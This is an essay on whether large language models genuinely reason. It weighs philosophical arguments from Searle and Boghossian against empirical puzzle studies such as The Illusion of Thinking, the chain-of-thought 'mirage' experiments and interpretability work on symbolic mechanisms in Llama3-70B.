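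Training selects a network's states in a similar way, but predicting the next token seems to favour states that track text rather than the things it describes. Millière and Buckner report a 2025 argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that later training can change this. Fine-tuning a model on people's preferences favours internal states that help it meet standards such as factual accuracy, and those states can acquire the function of carrying information about the world. They are causally linked to the world through the people who observed it and wrote the training text.

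If this is correct, a model can represent the world without a camera or a body, and having them would not guarantee that it does. Searle would agree that adding a camera and a body is not enough. When others suggested that a computer inside a robot would understand, he replied that the camera's signals would just be more meaningless characters to the person following the rules.

How widely Mollo and Millière's argument applies depends on what the training rewards. People who rate a model's answers can't always check them, and may prefer a plausible answer to a true one. The internal states that their ratings reinforce might then have the function of making answers sound right. The argument is more convincing when the raters know the facts or can look them up.

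Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. They argue that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT, if it had thoughts about the world, would not respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that it has no such thoughts. But people often mishandle evidence too, so the argument works only if there is a standard of rationality that people meet and language models don't. A supporter of Mollo and Millière could add that a model trained to be accurate has learned, to some extent, to use text as evidence about what the text describes.

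### How much understanding reasoning takes

Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, so it needs a further premise to show that a network cannot reason. If a network's states had no content, it could not reason even on permissive accounts of reasoning, because it would have no representations to reason with. But if its states have some content, the argument does not settle how much understanding reasoning requires.

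Grasping reasons may require rather little. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives an example from physics. If something is a Malament–Hogarth space-time, it has no Cauchy surface. This one is a Malament–Hogarth space-time, so it has no Cauchy surface. People can confidently draw this conclusion while knowing next to nothing about either concept, but they must understand "if" and "no", because the inference depends on those words. Similarly, someone who has never learned what "phlegmatic" means can work out that Mary is more phlegmatic than Michael if told that Mary is more phlegmatic than John and that John is more phlegmatic than Michael.

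Searle in the room doesn't understand even the logical words, but looking only at him is a mistake. The question is whether the process that produces the answers uses some states the way people who understand "if" and "no" use those words. Someone could find out by examining the rule book.

### Boghossian's taking condition

Boghossian asks what makes a sequence of thoughts an inference. One thought causing another can't be enough. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. He hasn't inferred the stain from seeing Aline.

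To show that the problem isn't just the roundabout route through a spilt drink, Boghossian imagines a habitually depressed man whose thought "I am having so much fun" directly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The man still isn't inferring anything, according to Boghossian, because he doesn't take the first thought to support the second. The taking condition requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of this.

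In the Mary example, suppose Tom adores Mary, and any talk of bravery makes him think she is braver than whoever was mentioned last. He learns that Mary is braver than John and that John is braver than Michael, and this makes him think that Mary is braver than Michael. The premises have caused a belief that they support, but Tom hasn't inferred it from them. Boghossian would say this is because Tom didn't take the premises to support it.

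An account that requires a general procedure for combining premises would also exclude Tom's case and the depressed man's, without mentioning taking. Tom would have had the same thought if he had learned that Michael was braver than both of the others, so his thought doesn't depend on how the premises fit together. The depressed man's thought doesn't depend on any support either. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also argues that we can understand inference without the taking condition.

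Boghossian has further reasons for the condition. He describes reasoning as something a person does to work out what follows, rather than something that merely happens to them. The condition also helps explain why a mathematician should worry on discovering that an argument makes its conclusion only probable, while a scientist may not mind. They took their premises to bear on the conclusion in different ways.

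The condition is hard for a network to meet, because combining the premises by a general procedure would not be enough. A model can write "it follows that", but this doesn't show that it meets the condition, because the words might have no influence on its answer.

### What the Tortoise said

The simplest way to understand taking is as a belief. The trouble with this goes back to Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), in which the Tortoise accepts the premises of a short geometrical argument but not its conclusion. Achilles persuades the Tortoise to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise adds this to the list of premises and asks why the conclusion follows now. With Mary as the example, the list would begin:

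1. Mary is braver than John.
2. John is braver than Michael.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, Mary is braver than Michael.
4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, Mary is braver than Michael.

If every inference needed, as a further premise, the belief that its premises support its conclusion, the list of premises would never end and nobody would conclude anything.

One way to stop the regress is to keep the belief in the background, where it influences the inference without being a premise. But a premise differs from a background belief in that the conclusion is based on it. Boghossian objects that this relies on the idea of basing, which an account of inference was supposed to explain. Another option is to treat taking as an intuition, in which the conclusion seems to follow from the premises. Intuitions arguably don't need justification as beliefs do, but it remains unclear how having one gets a thinker from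 the premises to the conclusion.

John Broome appeals to rules instead. He holds that a person who reasons applies a rule to the contents of their beliefs and so constructs a new belief. A rule isn't another premise, so it doesn't go on the Tortoise's list. Boghossian finds this attractive, partly because it explains why someone who can reason about wet streets can also reason about space-times. But he thinks the regress comes back. Suppose someone follows the rule of answering every email immediately. They know the rule, notice that an email has arrived, and conclude that they must answer it. If following a rule always requires an inference like this, inference can't consist in following rules.

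The regress would end if a mechanism in the brain led from premises to conclusion without consulting anything. Boghossian accepts that automatic reasoning may work this way, but he denies that such a mechanism could fully explain active reasoning, in which people are aware, or can become aware, of why they move from some beliefs to others. According to *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016), Boghossian's argument leads to the view that inference is primitive, meaning that nobody can analyse it into anything simpler.

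That is hard to accept, and it underestimates what a mechanism can do. A computer doesn't need to store line 3 because it is built to produce the conclusion whenever it has lines 1 and 2. Human brains must do something similar at some point, since they can't hold an endless list. Even if people are also aware that their premises support the conclusion, that awareness still has to lead them to the conclusion somehow. It is hard to see why a mechanism could do this in a brain but not in a network.

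### Children, animals and quick inferences

The taking condition also seems to exclude too much. In one of Boghossian's own examples, Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind the tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but a young child may have no concept of one belief supporting another. McHugh and Way raise the same worry about animals. They think it remains even if taking is an intuition, because an intuition that the premises support the conclusion would involve the same concepts.

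Many adult inferences raise a similar difficulty. Boghossian concedes elsewhere that when an adult quickly infers from the rain that the streets are wet, there seems to be no state of taking. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) describes a slower kind of reasoning, "reasoning 2.0", in which someone asks what follows from a belief, has a conclusion occur to them, considers whether it is plausible, and only then accepts it. People reason like this when they work out a proof or ask whether there is good evidence for the conventional wisdom about an election. Boghossian thinks this kind is more common than philosophers now tend to admit, but not the most common.

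Wright (2012) adds a problem about proof by contradiction, in which someone supposes a claim, derives a contradiction from it, and concludes that it is false. They end up with no premise that they believe and also take to support the conclusion. Boghossian thinks his account extends naturally to such cases.

Still, something would be badly wrong with a person who said, "My horoscope promises great things, so I'll pass the test, but horoscopes don't support conclusions like that." The taking condition explains this as a contradiction, because drawing the conclusion requires thinking that the horoscope supports it. McHugh and Way suggest a weaker explanation, that people can't infer a conclusion from premises they think fail to support it. This doesn't require any view about support, so it allows that Luke, animals and a network with no such views can reason.

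The taking condition is therefore more plausible for reflective reasoning than for reasoning in general. Boghossian has a good argument for caring about reflective reasoning, which is that fully rational people must be able to check conclusions that just occur to them. A network that could never do this would lack something important, but it might still reason as Luke does. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, sets an even lower standard. He argues that once we see that language models aren't simply parroting their training data, we need little further argument to show that they make inferences. That is too quick if the models rely on shallow rules that combine what they have memorised, but the standard is no higher than the one we ordinarily apply to a child.

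### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also objects that a simulation of a process is not the process. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, or a simulation of digestion to digest a pizza. He concludes that we shouldn't expect a simulation of thinking to think.

Kempt and Lavie accept the word "simulated" but reject the conclusion. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that a system can have this ability purely in its behaviour. In their view, understanding is useful but optional. They note that people also learn much of their reasoning by copying others, and often use shortcuts without grasping the principles behind them.

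Arithmetic shows why a simulated storm is a poor comparison for simulated reasoning. The storm simulation produces numbers that describe rain, but no water. A program that simulates someone multiplying 47 by 36 produces 1,692, which is the actual answer and can be used on a bill or in another calculation. Likewise, if a simulated mathematician produces a valid proof, the theorem has been proved.

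Searle anticipated this reply. A computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2" doesn't understand that the symbol means four, and Searle insists that the difference between simulating and duplicating applies to thinking about arithmetic as much as to feeling angst. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the corresponding view that even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. But Searle also says that a desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", meaning that its states aren't about anything. If so, the adding machine really calculates without thinking about numbers.

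Whether a simulation is the real thing therefore depends on the process being simulated. A computer can only describe a process that consists of changes in a particular material, as rain does, but it can carry out a process that consists of using some information to produce other information, provided it reproduces the right steps. The Churchlands give the example of an artificial retina that Carver Mead and colleagues built from electronic circuits modelled on a cat's retina. It contains none of the chemicals that nerve cells use, but it responds to real light as it arrives, and its output closely resembles that of a living retina. It can't see, because it isn't connected to anything like the rest of a visual system, but it performs some of the processing that seeing involves.

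Searle would reply that reasoning also requires thoughts with content, which no amount of computing can supply. This objection is a reason to ask where a network's content comes from, as Mollo and Millière do, but the comparison with a simulated storm does not strengthen it.

Kempt and Lavie's definition is too generous in a different way, because if reasoning were purely a matter of behaviour, Blockhead would reason too. Their stronger point is that reasoning models build on their own output. If changing an intermediate result in a model's written multiplication would change its answer accordingly, the model is calculating rather than just imitating the look of a calculation.

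## The objection that language models retrieve and recombine

A language model that correctly answers 47 times 36 may have carried out the multiplication, or it may have arrived at the answer by drawing on similar problems in its training data. Sceptics think models usually do something like the second. They claim that models interpolate, which means filling the gaps between training examples, including examples of how people set out an argument. This doesn't require models to copy whole answers, so the objection is consistent with the fact that they produce text nobody has written before.

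Interpolation can look like knowledge of a rule. Suppose someone knows only that 2 squared is 4 and 4 squared is 16, and draws a straight line through the two points. The line gives 10 for 3 squared, which is close to the right answer, 9. But it gives 52 for 10 squared, which is 100. The sceptics similarly predict that language models will do well on problems built like those in their training and badly on problems with an unfamiliar structure, even when the logic is no harder.

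### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls what language models do "approximate retrieval". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he places it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, a reasoning model is just a language model with more specific training. It has learned from a vast number of worked solutions and combines pieces of them into a plausible result, and its chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory.

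The hypothesis would explain why models have improved so steadily in mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, and developers can use the results to train models. Kambhampati thinks that models usually haven't learned the algorithm for a type of problem, and that they can follow steps only up to an "inference horizon". Newer models can follow more steps, though the improvement is uneven. Kambhampati doesn't deny that the models work, and said "We are in wondrous times" about an OpenAI model solving a famous open problem in mathematics in 2026.

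Whether retrieval rules out reasoning depends on what the models retrieve. A pupil who remembers the method of long multiplication and applies it to two new numbers is retrieving something but also following a rule. If models retrieve general methods and apply them to new contents, they reason by permissive standards. Approximate retrieval is an alternative to reasoning only if the models retrieve something narrower, such as fragments of solutions that work for particular contents.

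### Parrots and plausible explanations

The best-known slogan for this view comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Much of the paper was about the risks of ever larger models, such as their energy use and the biases in their training text. It also argued that a language model strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to their meaning, and that readers supply the meaning.

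Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, apply a similar view to abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning might suggest a weak battery or thickened oil, and add that the battery is the most likely cause. Floridi and colleagues think this only looks like abduction, because the model has learned which causes people usually mention for which effects, and how they phrase their conclusions, but doesn't check its hypotheses against reality.

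A mechanic on the telephone can't look under the bonnet, but may still reason well about which fault best fits the symptoms. Critics are right that the model can't look either, but that doesn't show that it didn't reason.

Floridi and colleagues also consider the objection that models sometimes do better than people on reasoning tests. They reply that such a model resembles a student who has studied many worked solutions and can handle a new problem in the same format, but may fail if the problem has a twist. This is a testable prediction. They concede that models can recombine known pieces in new ways, for example by putting two facts together to answer a question, but they classify this as statistical inference.

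### Does a word predictor only predict words?

Højer defends the sceptical view with a mathematical description of language models. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens, L, and those tokens fix the probabilities of the next one. It is therefore a Markov chain whose states are strings of tokens. A Markov kernel, written κ, is the function that assigns these probabilities:

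κ(next token | context)

Training fits the kernel to the statistics of the training text, and nothing in this process forces it to be logically consistent. Højer argues that when a model treats two logically equivalent questions alike, it has learned to do so from regularities in the data, and does so only approximately. Højer concludes that the models match statistical patterns and do not genuinely reason.

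A language model can be correctly described as a Markov chain, but this doesn't show that it only retrieves and recombines text. A computer with finite memory that runs a theorem prover is also a Markov chain, one in which every probability is 0 or 1. The chain's kernel gives the probability of each output for a given input, but doesn't specify how the system computes it. A language model can't store a complete table the way Blockhead does, so it has to compute the probabilities, and its method could be shallow or general.

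A more common argument is that a model only predicts the next word, because that is what developers train it to do. Millière and Buckner call this kind of reasoning the redescription fallacy, which means describing a system in low-level terms and concluding, without further evidence, that it can't also have some higher-level ability. The same reasoning would imply that a calculator can't add, because it only switches transistors on and off.

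The training goal doesn't determine what a network learns, either. Nanda's network was trained on modular addition with the same goal throughout, yet it first memorised sums and later used a general method. Likewise, if a text lists who is braver than whom and ends with the question of who is bravest, one good way to predict the next word is to work out the order. A model might do that, or it might rely on a shortcut that is usually right, such as choosing the first name in the text.

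Højer's own definitions suggest how to find out. Let x be a question and t(x) the same question after a change that preserves its logic. A model is approximately invariant under such changes if, for every t,

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. In other words, rewording the question should hardly change the model's predictions. A second definition requires that if y follows from x by a logical rule, the model should give y a probability close to 1. Højer thinks that passing such tests would show only that the kernel is stable. But Højer also cites failures on them as evidence that models don't reason. If failures count against reasoning, successes should count in its favour, although they can't prove it.

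### The same logic in a new form

In the Mary example, replacing the names with made-up words or adding a remark about John's hat should make no difference to someone who follows a rule. Extending the chain to ten people adds steps, so even a rule-follower might make more mistakes.

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Apple researchers, made changes of the first two kinds to school mathematics problems by varying the names and numbers and, in some versions, adding a remark irrelevant to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as evidence that irrelevant changes can greatly reduce the accuracy of leading models.

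In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved some analogy puzzles as well as people did. One kind of puzzle asks what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then set puzzles with the same logic in alphabets with the letters in a different order. People still did well, but the accuracy of GPT models fell sharply. Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that a version of GPT-4 that could run code solved the puzzles.

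These findings come from much older models and don't show how today's models would perform. The tests are also hard to reuse, because later models may have trained on published versions of them. Good scores can mislead too. Quanta Magazine reports that Mitchell's group later found reasoning models solving carefully designed visual puzzles using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

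The most widely discussed test of this kind varied the length of problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models at Apple. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, partly because models did worse on a 2025 school competition than on the 2024 one, although people had done better on the 2025 one. Perhaps the older problems had found their way into the training data. The researchers therefore chose four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

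| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 trips for three pairs |
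| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones | Depends on the arrangement |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other models each made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored close to zero.

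Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. Most failed at River Crossing with only three pairs. As the puzzles got harder, the models' chains of thought grew longer at first, then became shorter near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, though the models then only had to carry it out.

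The best evidence for retrieval comes from comparing puzzles. With ten disks, Claude made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but in River Crossing it managed only about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web. This fits the sceptics' view, but the puzzles also require different methods. Someone who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi can work out each move directly, whereas River Crossing usually requires searching for moves that won't cause trouble later.

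### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the experiment's design. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, writing out the solution would take far more than the models' limit of 64,000 tokens, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on those versions. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

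The point about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues restricted their revised analysis of River Crossing to puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Their main finding about River Crossing still held, because the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards. They also dropped versions of the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. The output limit can't explain the remaining failures, because the eight-disk solution has 255 moves, which fit easily within the limit, and the first mistake typically came around move 40.

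Lawsen's program is weak evidence against retrieval. Writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so models could have learned one almost word for word.

A better reply is that small errors accumulate. A system that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will solve the five-disk puzzle about 73 per cent of the time, the seven-disk puzzle 28 per cent, and the eight-disk puzzle only 8 per cent. Its accuracy collapses even though its method stays the same. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, backed Apple's conclusion in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) but granted that many people also get the eight-disk version wrong.

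However, random slips at a constant rate don't explain everything. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 moves with ten. If it were equally likely to slip on every move, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both puzzles.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) directly tested the explanation based on output length. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. That version can be solved in 197 trips by repeating a simple pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so the model could follow a simple procedure for a long time. The hardest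 version had only five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of trips work. Output length alone therefore doesn't explain when the model succeeds or fails.

### Newer models

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He gave no data, but said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

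In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. None of the models was as new as GPT-5.5, so the study doesn't test Bubeck's claim, but it shows some progress since Apple's experiment. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable on River Crossing as it got harder, and GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems at all six levels of difficulty. But every model eventually failed at Checker Jumping, and only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level. Success on one type of puzzle often didn't carry over to another.

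Utsho and colleagues interpret sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect a system that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually. But they also point out that small errors compound over long solutions, so a system that follows the right algorithm but makes occasional mistakes would collapse too. The uneven performance across puzzles is better evidence for their view.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* provides some evidence about GPT-5.5 itself, from a different test. It examines how the two models behaved in unfamiliar game-like environments, each solved by at least two people without special training. In one environment, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but didn't build a plan on it. Instead it kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. Opus 4.7 tended to settle confidently on a wrong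 theory. If a model relies on approximate retrieval, we would expect it to reach for familiar games. But people also try to understand a new game by comparing it with ones they know, and GPT-5.5's difficulty was in giving up the comparisons that didn't fit.

### The Arizona State experiment

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models have trained on, so it is hard to tell which problems are new to them. Zhao and colleagues, at Arizona State University, avoided this difficulty by training their own models from scratch on artificial problems built from two operations on strings of letters. "Replace" swaps each letter for the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to write the intermediate result before the answer.

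The models were right every time on combinations of operations they had practised. The researchers then trained models on "replace, replace", "replace, shift" and "shift, replace", and tested them on "shift, shift". The models wrote the correct intermediate step every time, but only 0.01 per cent of their answers were right. They seemed to follow the most similar combination from their training. In another test, models that had practised only "replace, shift" had to do "shift, replace". All their answers were right, because the order doesn't affect the result, but all their intermediate steps were wrong.

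Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and sometimes added or removed letters to bring the length back to four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the range of the training data.

They support this with a theorem, which in simplified form is:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

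B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the training and test problems differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it allows large errors on unfamiliar problems but doesn't predict them. Once Δ reaches one half, 2BΔ is at least B, so the limit rules out no possible error. For entirely new combinations Δ is 1, and the theorem holds whether a model has learned the rules perfectly or learned nothing useful.

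The experiment itself is stronger evidence, since the researchers knew exactly what the models had been trained on. Still, training on three combinations of two operations does little to make a network learn a general way of combining them. Lake and Baroni's network, trained on a long series of problems with changing rules, did much better with new combinations, though not perfectly. Zhao and colleagues' models also learned a new combination quickly when it made up about 0.015 per cent of the data in a further round of training. Zhao and colleagues take this to show how much models depend on familiar patterns, but it could equally mean that the models had already learned most of what they needed for the new combination.

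In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to support conclusions about large ones. The revised study partly answers this. It includes models with up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, and reports similar trends after further training of two existing models with 8 and 14 billion. Goedecke also argues that applying fixed operations to letters is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and noticing mistakes. This definition seems too strict, because working out that Mary is braver than Michael is reasoning but takes no change of approach. His distinction still limits what the study shows about reasoning models, whose output often abandons one approach for another.

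Goedecke's best objection is that Zhao and colleagues didn't test people. Human experts also reason worse outside their own fields, so doing worse on unfamiliar problems doesn't by itself show that a model can't reason. But most people who understood the "shift" operation could probably apply it twice.

Zhao and colleagues' earlier example of a contradiction came from a commercial model, a Gemini model that worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal one. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports a test in which GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered the same question correctly. One answer from each model is too little evidence to show that the older model never reasoned or how the newer ones got the question right.

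### Telling retrieval from rule use

A more useful test would compare problems that need the same steps but differ in how familiar they are to the model. If the model retrieves solutions, its accuracy should rise with the number of similar problems in its training data. If it follows a rule, its accuracy should depend mainly on the number and difficulty of the steps. Apple's comparison of the Tower of Hanoi with River Crossing can't separate these explanations, because the puzzles differ in both familiarity and the steps they need.

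The kind of mistake a model makes can also help distinguish retrieval from rule-following. A model that retrieves should tend to give the answer to a familiar problem when it gets a slightly altered one, as the Arizona State models did. If it is told that Ann is the mother of Beth and Beth is the mother of Carol, it might call Ann the mother of Carol, because so many chains of comparisons end with the same relation between the first and last items. A model that follows rules but loses track of long chains should instead make mistakes at various points, and do better if it can write down its progress.

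*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports on small models trained on Apple's four puzzles. On one puzzle, a model solved 84 per cent of problems at sizes eight and nine and 75 per cent at size ten, all larger than the problems in its training. A GPT-2 model solved none of these larger problems. On the Tower of Hanoi, the best model solved only the one-disk version, and no model solved River Crossing at all. Networks may therefore learn something general about one kind of problem and very little about another, so results on one task don't settle the matter for neural networks in general.

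Behavioural tests are also limited because a sceptic can always suggest that a successful model had seen something similar enough. Approximate retrieval is a testable hypothesis only if its defenders say in advance which problems are too unfamiliar for retrieval to solve. Researchers can instead look for the rule inside the network. If a model has worked out the order of Mary, John and Michael, some internal state should represent that order, and swapping two of the people in that state should change the model's answers to every question that depends on the order.

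## Whether rule-like operations form inside trained networks

To find out whether a network has derived something its input implies, such as an order of bravery, researchers usually start by trying to read it from the network's activity. They run the network on many inputs, record one layer's activity, and train a very simple model, called a probe, to predict the feature they are looking for from the recordings. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb must agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". If a probe can predict whether the subject is singular or plural, even in sentences it wasn't trained on, the activity carries that information.

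The network might still not use the information a probe detects. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a probe can detect information without showing how the model gets from it to an output. Researchers therefore also change the network's activity to see how its output changes. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at choosing the verb. In a more precise method, called activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy part of its activity from one run into the other. If the copied part carries the number of the subject, copying it from "The key to the cabinet" into "The keys to the cabinet" should change the predicted verb from "are" to "is".

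The same idea gives a definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Each variable V in the algorithm must correspond to some internal state h of the network, and changing the state must have the same effect as changing the variable:

network's answer to x, with h taken from x′ = algorithm's answer to x, with V taken from x′

Suppose x contains premises that put Mary first and Michael last, x′ contains premises that put Michael first and Mary last, and V is the order of the three people. After the change, the algorithm answers that Michael is braver than Mary, so the network should too. Millière and Buckner note that the match is usually only approximate in practice.

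### Patterns made of arbitrary words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on Llama3-70B, a language model whose weights are public. They gave it problems of this kind:

- lamp river lamp
- cloud seven cloud
- green table …

The answer is "green", because each example has the pattern ABA. If the examples had been "lamp river river" and "cloud seven seven", the pattern would have been ABB and the answer "table". Yang and colleagues chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on an association between "green" and "table". It was right 95 per cent of the time. Gary Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules.

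Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between tokens in different ways. Yang and colleagues identified three groups of heads that solve the problem together.

In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" identify the role of the last word in each example. Such a head compares the last word with the two before it and adds a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ to the last word's vector. Each a measures how well the last word matches one of the earlier words, and each v mainly encodes that earlier word's position rather than the word itself. In "lamp river lamp", a₁ is close to 1 and a₂ close to 0, so the head adds roughly v₁, which means "same as the first word". It adds roughly the same vector in "cloud seven cloud", although the words are different.

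In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use these results to predict the role of the missing word. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" then find the word with that role in the incomplete line and make it the likely answer.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of problems. The partner of the problem above would be:

- river lamp lamp
- seven cloud cloud
- table green …

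The pattern is now ABB, but the examples still end in "lamp" and "cloud", and the answer is still "green". If the copied activity carries only the identity of these words, the model's answer to the first problem should not change. If it carries roles, the model should apply the ABB pattern to the first problem and answer "table", which is wrong for both original problems. Copying the output of the symbol abstraction heads or the symbolic induction heads did push the model towards "table".

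Yang and colleagues measured the push by comparing the scores that the model gives to the two words before it converts them into probabilities:

effect = (table − green, after copying) − (table − green, before copying)

If "table" was 5 points behind before the copying and 2 points ahead afterwards, the effect is 7. For the retrieval heads, the researchers used pairs of problems with the same pattern but with the last two words switched, so that copying carried over the particular word. When they disabled the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers to do the same damage.

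Yang and colleagues present this as evidence against the "approximate retrieval" account, in which the model retrieves something similar from its training. It is hard to reconcile with that account unless the model retrieves a general procedure. But the roles were not perfectly abstract, since the activity that carried them also kept some trace of the particular words. The copying experiments used only 20 problems, all of which the model had solved, so they don't explain why it failed on the 5 per cent of problems it got wrong.

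### What kind of training produces roles

Only the company that made Llama3-70B can retrain it on different data to see where these heads come from, so Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained their own networks on the ABA and ABB patterns. Most had the same design as GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. One example came before each incomplete line.

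Li and Webb averaged the activity at the example's last word over many ABA problems, did the same for ABB problems, and then used the two averages to swap the role in a new problem:

new activity = old activity − ABA average + ABB average

The flip rate is the share of problems in which the network then gave the answer that the opposite rule requires. It depended heavily on how varied the training was:

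| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training problems | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Number of words | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% with 500 |
| Number of rules, using 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of words that always had the same role | Near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |

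With 200 training problems, the networks had only memorised the answers. The networks in the last row solved new problems almost perfectly, whether or not they had formed roles.

Suppose "lamp", "cloud" and "green" appear only as A in the training data, and "river", "seven" and "table" only as B. The network can then answer with the first word of the incomplete line if the example ends in an A word, and with the second if it ends in a B word, without comparing any words. Li and Webb tested for such shortcuts by reversing the roles. Given "river lamp river" and then "table green", the rule requires "table", but the shortcut gives "green", because "river" has always been a B word. Networks trained on 100 words with fixed roles failed this test, but networks trained on a larger vocabulary passed it even when every word had a fixed role in training, perhaps because comparing words is easier than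 remembering the roles of thousands of them.

A network can solve new problems even when its flip rate is low. Networks trained on 100 words with no fixed roles were already solving at least 95 per cent of new problems when their flip rate was 5 per cent. Li and Webb think these networks were relying on simple statistics of the words. After much more training, the flip rate rose sharply. The network that learned modular addition also changed its method late in training.

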